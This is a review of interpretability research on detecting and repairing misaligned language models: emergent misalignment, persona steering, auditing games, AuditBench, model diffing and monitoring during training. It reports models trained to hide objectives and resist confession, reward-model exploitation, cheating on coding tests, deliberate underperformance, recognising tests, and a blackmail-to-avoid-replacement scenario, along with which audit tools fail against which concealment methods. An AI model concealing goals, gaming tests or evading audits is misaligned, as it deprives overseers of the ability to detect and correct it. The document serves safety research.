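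Across six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report that the penalty consistently balanced safety and performance better than several alternatives, including a penalty on changes to the model's outputs, which requires no interpretation.

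But when they trained for much longer, the misalignment returned. Their evidence suggests the model had begun to produce it through other features or layers. Changes to the method restored only part of its effect. The same could happen with concept ablation, since removing "grass" from one layer does not stop a classifier from learning to recognise fences, leads and other things that often appear near dogs outdoors.

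### Adding a bad trait during training

Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed another remedy based on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". Like other steering directions, the "evil" vector is a difference of averages: the model's average activations under an instruction to be evil minus those under an instruction to be helpful.

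Developers can subtract this vector while a finished model generates text. In preventive steering, they instead add it only during fine-tuning. Suppose a model's activations normally have an "evil" strength of 0, but the model can fit some harmful training examples only if that strength is 5. If the developers add 5 during fine-tuning, the weights do not need to change to supply it, so the strength returns to 0 when the developers stop adding the vector.

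Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared preventive steering with simpler defences. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table averages their results over the four datasets. The last column shows how often the model produced the narrow bad behaviour it was trained on, which indicates how much the defence still let it learn.

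| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Narrow behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Penalty on changes to the outputs | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Instruction to be evil during training | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% extra harmless data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
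| 5% extra harmless data, chosen by the researchers' method | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Better data again came close to matching the method based on internals. Kaczér and colleagues chose harmless examples to which an ordinary model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. They also filtered out refusals, which had made the model less coherent. They consider this the best defence overall because it prevented most of the misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task.

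That conclusion depends partly on what a developer wants. If the narrow behaviour is itself harmful, suppressing it is a benefit. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, preventive steering also protected better than 5% of chosen data, averaging 0.6% misaligned answers compared with 4.5%. The researchers ran most of these tests only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

Preventive steering did not reduce performance on harmless supervised tasks. A model trained to answer questions in Faroese scored higher with steering (48.8%) than without it (41.6%). But steering impaired reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. Without steering, reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With the "evil" vector added at the usual strength, accuracy fell to 38%, and at a fifth of that strength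 it did not improve. Instructing the model to be evil caused no such problem, so the damage seems to come from changing the activations rather than from the persona.

A persona vector may also need updating as a model develops. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken early in the training of the language model Apertus-8B could steer its finished, instruction-following version, but later vectors generally worked better. "Evil" vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished version.

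### Side effects that capability tests miss

Chen and Arditi recommended preventive steering in a 2025 follow-up because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But a model can keep its knowledge and still become more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happened in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on data that taught it to hallucinate or flatter users, and tried preventive steering at strengths from 0 to 3.

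MMLU accuracy never varied by more than 2.1 points as steering strength changed, but the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests often changed a lot. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the strongest steering against hallucination cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 91% to 6%, but the model still hallucinated in 70% of tests. The training data had probably already weakened the model's refusals, so steering may have mostly undone that damage.

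The effects of steering against flattery were smaller and varied between models and tests. On the same model, it reduced harmful answers on one benchmark from 67% to 61% but raised compliance with unsafe requests on another from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, but a developer who used only one benchmark could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

These results complicate the case for what Orgad and colleagues call "surgical interventions", which would correct one behaviour without changing others. A direction that researchers label "hallucination" may also affect refusals, which a reader could not tell from the label.

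Tang and colleagues found that preventive steering only partly suppressed the traits, whereas Kaczér and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by about 97%. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues measured traits that the training data taught directly, while Kaczér and colleagues measured bad behaviour that spread beyond the subject of the training data. Preventive steering may be better at stopping a learned behaviour from spreading to other subjects than at stopping the model from learning it.

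### Whether people had to know the fault in advance

Most of these repairs require someone to know roughly what could go wrong. To create a persona vector, researchers have to name the unwanted trait so that they can write instructions that produce it. BLOCK-EM requires a model that already has the fault, although the fault can have a different cause from the one being prevented. Features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found using bad financial advice also reduced misalignment from other kinds of training data. Kaczér and colleagues' method for choosing data also requires misaligned models, but it protected a model trained on insecure code even though those misaligned models had learned only from bad legal, medical and security advice.

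SHIFT requires less prior knowledge. People who know what a classifier should use can discover what it should not use by reading its features. Someone who had never suspected that the cat-and-dog classifier relied on grass could notice a "grass" feature and remove it. Concept ablation fine-tuning could work the same way if developers chose the concepts by inspecting the model instead of starting from a suspicion.

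The biography experiment is weak evidence for this advantage, because Marks and colleagues had built the gender cue into the data and knew about it when they judged the features. Reading a few dozen training biographies would also have exposed it, since every professor was a man. Other cues could be harder to judge, even once found. A feature for caring language, for instance, might reflect what nurses do or a stereotype about women.

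A fairer test would have one team hide a cue in the data and another try to repair the classifier without being told what the cue is. A third team could attempt the same repair using only the training data and the classifier's outputs. This would go further than existing tests of tools for finding unknown faults, because the teams would also have to correct the fault.

Even a successful repair would be hard to confirm without knowing the fault. Marks and colleagues needed biographies of male nurses and female professors to show that accuracy had risen from 61.9% to 93.1%. On data like the original training set, where gender predicted the right answer perfectly, removing the gender features could have made the classifier look worse.

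## Interpretability tools compared with simpler methods

Researchers can test whether a tool can find an unknown fault by planting one in a model and asking people who know nothing about the fault to investigate. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test, called an auditing game.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make. A reward model is an AI system that scores a chatbot's answers during training. One invented error was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores.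 The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model. After some open-ended work, they learned about one of its odd behaviours and had to explain the cause and list every other behaviour with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, all by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

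The best-performing team used SAEs. One researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features, and within 90 minutes found one that responded to training documents about reward-model errors. But Anthropic later found that semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found these documents equally well from the same prompt. The search needed no information from inside the model because the prompt and the documents both concern unwanted AI behaviour.

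The SAE had a clearer advantage in explaining why the model added chocolate to an omelette. A semantic search of the training data for the recipe returned only other recipes. Some of the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear, which semantic search could not have shown.

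Four teams are too few for a ranking. They also had different levels of access to the model and the data, so the game cannot show how much each kind of access helped. Anthropic notes that a real fault might not be traceable to a small set of documents, and says the work does not establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

### AuditBench's 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer cannot play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent as the investigator and gives it 56 models to audit. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others are rare, such as giving only positive feedback to users who say they are Anthropic researchers.

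The researchers made 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of hiding it. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model to hide the behaviour. In the weaker method, they trained it to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and in the stronger one they also penalised confessions.

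The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools. The table shows the reported overall success rates for individual black-box tools and for one white-box tool, honesty steering.

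| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The agent writes the start of the model's answer, has the model write the user's messages, or has it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Provides 50 summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and answer openings at a time | 51.6% |
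| Scaffolded user sampling | A helper model writes up to 100 varied contexts for the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes up to 100 varied texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction taken from honest and dishonest answers | 22.3% |

The other white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer as if it were the output), activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) and a second kind of steering based on prefilled confessions. The last two helped most, but the scaffolded black-box tools did better than any white-box tool, even on the models where white-box tools were most useful.

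### Success depended on how researchers planted the fault

White-box tools helped only on the easiest group of models. The table shows the average change in the agent's success rate with the five white-box tools, compared with chatting alone.

| Training that planted the behaviour | Training to hide it | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
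| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering lowers these averages. In the first row, it scored 11 points below chatting alone, so the other four tools must have gained about 11 points on average.

The first row may also somewhat overstate how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted the tools on 12 models that had six of the behaviours and the weaker training to hide them, then included these models in the main results. One of these models expresses scepticism about AI regulation, and it is also their main example of SAEs helping. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI governance. It identified the behaviour in 14 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion.

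How well the scaffolded tools worked also depended on how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups trained on documents. The four groups are the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The tool has the model continue plain text, which resembles training on documents, so it probably draws out the content of those documents. On the hardest group, models trained on conversations with the stronger hiding method, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chatting alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

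In this comparison, some white-box tools were less flexible than the scaffolded ones. The scaffolded tools generated new inputs based on a hint from the agent, while the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools returned results from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. The agent therefore could not inspect the SAE features active while a model behaved oddly, which is the method that explained the chocolate omelette in the auditing game.

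### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They gave the tool's outputs to a language model, which either guessed the behaviour or judged whether the outputs contained strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

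One problem is that agents do not use the tools enough. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. On models trained on documents, the plain tool found only about 15% of the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's answer with words it would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that only chatted with it, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They detected a model's deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chatting alone. But on models that strongly favor animal welfare, they succeeded in only 37 audits, compared with 60 for chatting alone. Honesty steering often made models report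 faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

Agents may not form the right hypothesis even when they have relevant evidence. One model wrote code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. SAEs showed features for the format of programming-competition problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also misread black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries plainly described a model's growing enthusiasm, agents mistook it for flattery.

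The test for strong evidence is easier than an audit because the judge already knows the answer. A feature about programming competitions looks useful to someone who knows that the model cheats on coding tests, but much less useful to someone considering thousands of possible faults. Part of the gap therefore arises because this kind of test can overstate how much a tool would help in an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

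### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

White-box tools did much better in an earlier comparison by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The researchers used a form of model diffing, the study of how a model changes during training. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts, then subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens.

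To interpret this difference, they inserted it into the model's activations on a neutral prompt to see which words became likely, and they used it to steer the model's answers to ordinary questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the likely words included "Culinary", and steering produced text about baking methods.

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. They graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required only the general subject, such as baking, while higher grades required details.

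| Agent's information | Queries allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with internal access used a tenth as many queries as the other agent and identified the broad aim more than twice as often. It did not do better on every kind of model. Prompting worked very well on models trained to play a word-guessing game, because asking them about the game was enough to reveal it.

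Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If all the training documents are about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always shifting its activations towards baking, even when the current text is about something else. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the difference direction with its value from the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models and lowered it on unrelated text in two of them. The shift therefore helped the models on the narrow training data and usually harmed them on unrelated text.

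The traces weakened when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Adding a tenth as much text reduced them substantially, and adding an equal amount kept the agents' average grade at or below 2. In some models, the added text also weakened the false beliefs the researchers were trying to plant. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces.

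This may help explain the AuditBench results. Its conversation-trained models learned from equal numbers of demonstrations and ordinary conversations, which should weaken any constant shift. Its document-trained models did not learn from such a mixture during the stage that planted the behaviour, and white-box tools helped on some of them. However, AuditBench did not test activation differences, and the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

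Researchers can also exploit these traces without reading a model's activations. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' outputs during text generation and aims to recover the planted content word for word. It describes the activation method's results as vague. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE method with a language model that reads both models' answers. Both methods missed a fine-tuned model's planted assumption that the user was a woman. They instead reported that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but a side effect of the training.

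### Model diffing on AuditBench

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, introduces a white-box and a black-box method and tests both on AuditBench.

The white-box method uses the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes each matrix of changes as a sum of simple patterns, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the patterns' strengths. The researchers keep only the strongest pattern in each matrix, add it to the original model, and ask the resulting model about its unusual traits. They hope the strongest patterns contain the planted behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training to hide it.

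This method is more likely to work if one pattern dominates. The stable rank, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁², measures roughly how many patterns matter, where each σ is the strength of one pattern. If the strengths are 10, 5 and 1, the stable rank is 126/100, or 1.26. According to the forum post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, most matrices in one AuditBench model had stable ranks between 1 and 2. AuditBench suits the method because its creators trained one small set of weights to plant each behaviour and another to hide it, then added the two together.

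The post reports success rates of 85–98% on models trained on documents but 18–38% on those trained on conversations. Its investigator was GPT-5, while the AuditBench agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, so any difference between their success rates could come from the model as well as the method.

The method may fail on conversation-trained models because they rarely confessed even before being trained to hide the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these models confessed on about 9% of test prompts at that stage, compared with about 51% for document-trained models. Undoing the training to hide a behaviour cannot produce a confession that the model would not have made without it.

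The method also did poorly on the model from Anthropic's auditing game, which had 52 related behaviours instead of one. It revealed none of them when it kept one pattern per matrix, and only three behaviours when it kept three patterns. In the second case, the investigator also began to suspect that reward models were involved.

The black-box method, adversarial decoding, compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to each possible next word. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "Anthropic" from 0.001% to 0.1%. The word would still almost never appear in an answer, but the method would amplify it because it had become 100 times as likely. The ICML paper reports that here, too, the output-based method performed as well as the white-box method, which requires access to the weights, and that adversarial decoding could also work without the original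 model by using a reference model prompted for safety.

### Training models to describe themselves

Another approach changes a model's weights so that it reports its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to have known behaviours. They then trained one small set of additional weights, the introspection adapter, that makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked. The adapter they tested on AuditBench was trained on about 600 such copies. Auditors can attach the adapter to a new model and ask about its behaviour without interpreting any activations.

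With the adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But Shenoy and colleagues used earlier AuditBench figures for this comparison. The revised figure for scaffolded text completion is 58.0%, almost the same as the adapter's.

The adapter looks more useful on models where other methods had failed. In an auditing game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, ten detection methods had failed to reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. With a version of the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers reported underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that did not underperform. The adapter also did not get the models to describe the exact behaviour correctly. On a copy of the model from Anthropic's game, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared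 with 2 without it, but the model never stated its aim of pleasing reward models.

A related method, *WaXup* (2026), uses a language model to read the changes in another model's weights and describe them in words. It generalised to new AuditBench behaviours and from the weaker hiding method to the stronger one, but larger changes in training, such as a move to reinforcement learning, remain difficult.

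### Sparse autoencoders and plain probes

Developers who already know which danger to look for can collect labelled examples of it and train a probe. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features would make such a probe more robust to distribution shift. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to rely less on spurious cues than one that could use every activation.

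The task was to detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's refusals). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

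Plain linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features did well on data similar to the training set but clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAE discards useful information, which explains part of the result. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe also did significantly worse on the new data, even though it could use every number in the reconstruction. They also suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case a linear probe could succeed by combining many concepts.

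SAEs did help the researchers notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. They removed these cues before comparing the probes, which may have helped the linear probes too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results for finding spurious correlations and poor data.

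Because a linear probe also reads activations, the experiment counts against SAEs but not against white-box tools in general. It also weakens the case for choosing tools by how well they reconstruct a model. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for usefulness, even though newer SAEs have improved on that metric. An SAE with a higher loss recovery might be no better at detecting harmful requests.

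### Pragmatic goals and full understanding

After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help investigate unexplained failures. But they argued that if SAEs were a major advance, researchers should have found more tasks on which SAEs beat simple methods.

In December 2025, the team set out a broader programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wants researchers to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and to measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for those problems. It recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing, and developing complex ones only if these fail. The programme also allows curiosity-driven work, with a time limit and a proxy task to check the result.

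In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, the team's leader, gave the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described probes as a simple, boring technique that works, and called for a range of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe.

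In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously tested. He accepts that less ambitious approaches may have more immediate value, but argues that understanding a model's mechanisms can make it much easier to find out what is really happening.

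The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress. A proxy task can show that a tool adds nothing, as the harmful-request test did, but only for problems that researchers can already turn into a test. A full explanation might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for. Until researchers have one, they need a way to tell whether they are getting closer. Small circuits are an uncertain guide because Drori's work suggests that some do not match what the model computes.

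### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Almost all of these comparisons use planted faults, because researchers can only score an audit if they know what it should find. A planted fault usually comes from brief training on one subject, and the researchers have a copy of the model from before that training. A natural fault may develop gradually from varied data, alongside many other changes. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could make AuditBench's models easier to audit than models with natural faults.

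Some tools could have serious problems without a clean earlier copy of the model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by training an introspection adapter on a model that already had a hidden behaviour. The model reported the behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter. Model diffing would have a similar problem if both of the models it compares had the same fault.

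Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Every model in AuditBench was trained to resist questioning, but a developer would not train a model to hide a fault the developer did not know about. AuditBench recommends testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which kind of training best resembles future cases. A white-box tool tested only on document-trained models with the weaker hiding method would have looked helpful, while the same tool tested only on the hardest group would probably have looked harmful.

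Some researchers are trying to make planted faults more natural. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores a model with a planted fault partly by how closely it resembles the original. Ideally, a classifier trying to tell the two models' written reasoning apart would be right only 50% of the time, and the differences between their activations would produce no words related to the planted fault. The second criterion removes an unfair advantage for activation-based tools, but it assumes that natural faults leave no such traces. If some do, a benchmark built this way would underestimate the tools that can detect them.

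Testing tools on natural faults would avoid that assumption. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training between 3% and 25% of a model's weights towards a suspected behaviour, which brings out the behaviour more strongly in models that already have it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, and the researchers also applied it to behaviours that had arisen naturally in publicly available models. An auditor still has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it. Researchers can check the faults a tool finds, but they have no complete list of a model's natural faults to show how many it missed.

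## Interpretability in developers' own safety work

Developers also use interpretability tools on models whose faults nobody planted. Their accounts are case reports, and none includes a parallel audit without the tools for comparison.

### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs from copies of the models they studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a layer's activations at a single token and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original activations from this description alone.

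Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser, giving higher rewards to descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions. Suppose a model has written the first line of a couplet and already represents "rabbit" as the rhyme for the second. Adding "rabbit" to the description "a funny poem about food" will make the reconstruction more accurate, so training favours mentioning the rhyme even though nobody labelled it.

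The rewards do not require readable text, so the two copies could develop a code that people cannot read. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without that step, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. As with an SAE, this score does not measure whether the unexplained variance matters.

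### Unexpected replies in Russian

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

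The model seemed to treat small cues as evidence of the user's native language. The researchers suspected that this came from fine-tuning examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. They later found such examples in the training data.

This is a strong case report because the descriptions led to a specific, correct prediction about the data. To confirm the cause, Anthropic would have to train a model without those examples and see whether the foreign-language replies stopped. A program that compared the language of each prompt with that of its reply could also have found the examples without access to the model's internals, but someone would first have had to think of running it.

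In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features influence an output, and found that a feature for "ends with 91" was already active while the model read the problem. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

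### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. To look for unspoken recognition, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript. They counted a transcript as test-aware if another language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This judge agreed with the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

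By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from coding work inside Anthropic, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat 4% as an approximate noise floor.

With only 50 transcripts, the true floor could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Small judge errors also add up, because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 description in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

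The researchers also tried to change how strongly the model suspected a test. Adding a direction for test awareness to its activations raised the measure on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the measure. This shows that the NLA can detect the concept of a test when it is inserted, but not that the model suspects a test on its own. As a more natural check, the researchers rewrote prompts to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same across 11 evaluations, although several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

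Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. In a scenario that tested whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, the model mentioned a test more often than the NLA detected one, probably because 50 random tokens can miss the relevant part of a long reply.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. When the researchers checked claims against the input text, broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

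The researchers tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A claim about the model itself, such as "the model suspects a test", is harder to check because there is no text to compare it with. Researchers can test such a claim by editing the description, reconstructing the activations from both versions, and steering the model with the difference. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", the model often ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time.

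In a second experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced more odd answers than steering in a random direction. This suggests the descriptions captured information the model was using. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

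### Finding a hidden aim without the training data

AI agents with an NLA could also identify the hidden aim of the model from Anthropic's auditing game without access to its training data. The only team without that data had failed in the original game, and SAEs did not reliably help the agents. In a typical successful attempt, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this behaviour to known errors in reward models.

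The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the model's individual behaviours. It also gave no benefit when agents could search just the early training data, where a search for "reward model" found the documents about reward-model errors almost immediately.

Some of the researchers' choices favoured the NLA. They trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors, and NLAs trained on a later layer did not reveal the aim. Someone investigating an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules gave too little. The change may be fair, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

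NLAs also take a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 AI chips. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million more, so auditors have to choose which tokens to describe.

### The features behind misaligned answers

In December 2025, OpenAI published a cheaper way to choose where to look, using SAE features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied prompts to which the same model sometimes gave a bad answer and sometimes a good one. To estimate how much a feature contributed to an answer, they calculated

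δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activations at one token of the prompt, and ā is the model's average activations over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the answer's loss changes as the activations change. A feature scores highly if it is more active than usual and makes the answer more likely.

Suppose a feature is 4 units stronger than average. If the gradient of the bad answer's loss along the feature's direction is −0.2, δ is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so returning the feature to its average would raise that loss by about 0.8 nats. If the gradient for the good answer is 0.1, δ is −0.4. The difference between the two is 1.2. The researchers averaged such differences over tokens and pairs of answers. Measuring the effects exactly would require a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million features.

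They tried this on two models. One had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. For each model, they steered with the 100 features that had the highest attribution scores, and with the 100 whose activation differed most between the faulty model and a sound one. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour. BLOCK-EM used a similar difference in activation to first select features, so attribution might improve that method too.

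The same feature scored highest for both models. Strengthening it in models without the faults increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsements by 40%. It was most active on heated political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive text, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

Their experiments show that the feature can cause both faults, but not that suppressing it would be a good repair. Suppressing it might have side effects, such as changing how a model discusses politics. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report testing for such side effects or changing a deployed model.

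### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic used SAEs on a larger scale while training Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It then flagged sampled training transcripts in which a feature's peak strength was in the top 1% of a reference set. A language model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed irrelevant ones, such as fiction about deception, and people reviewed the most concerning groups.

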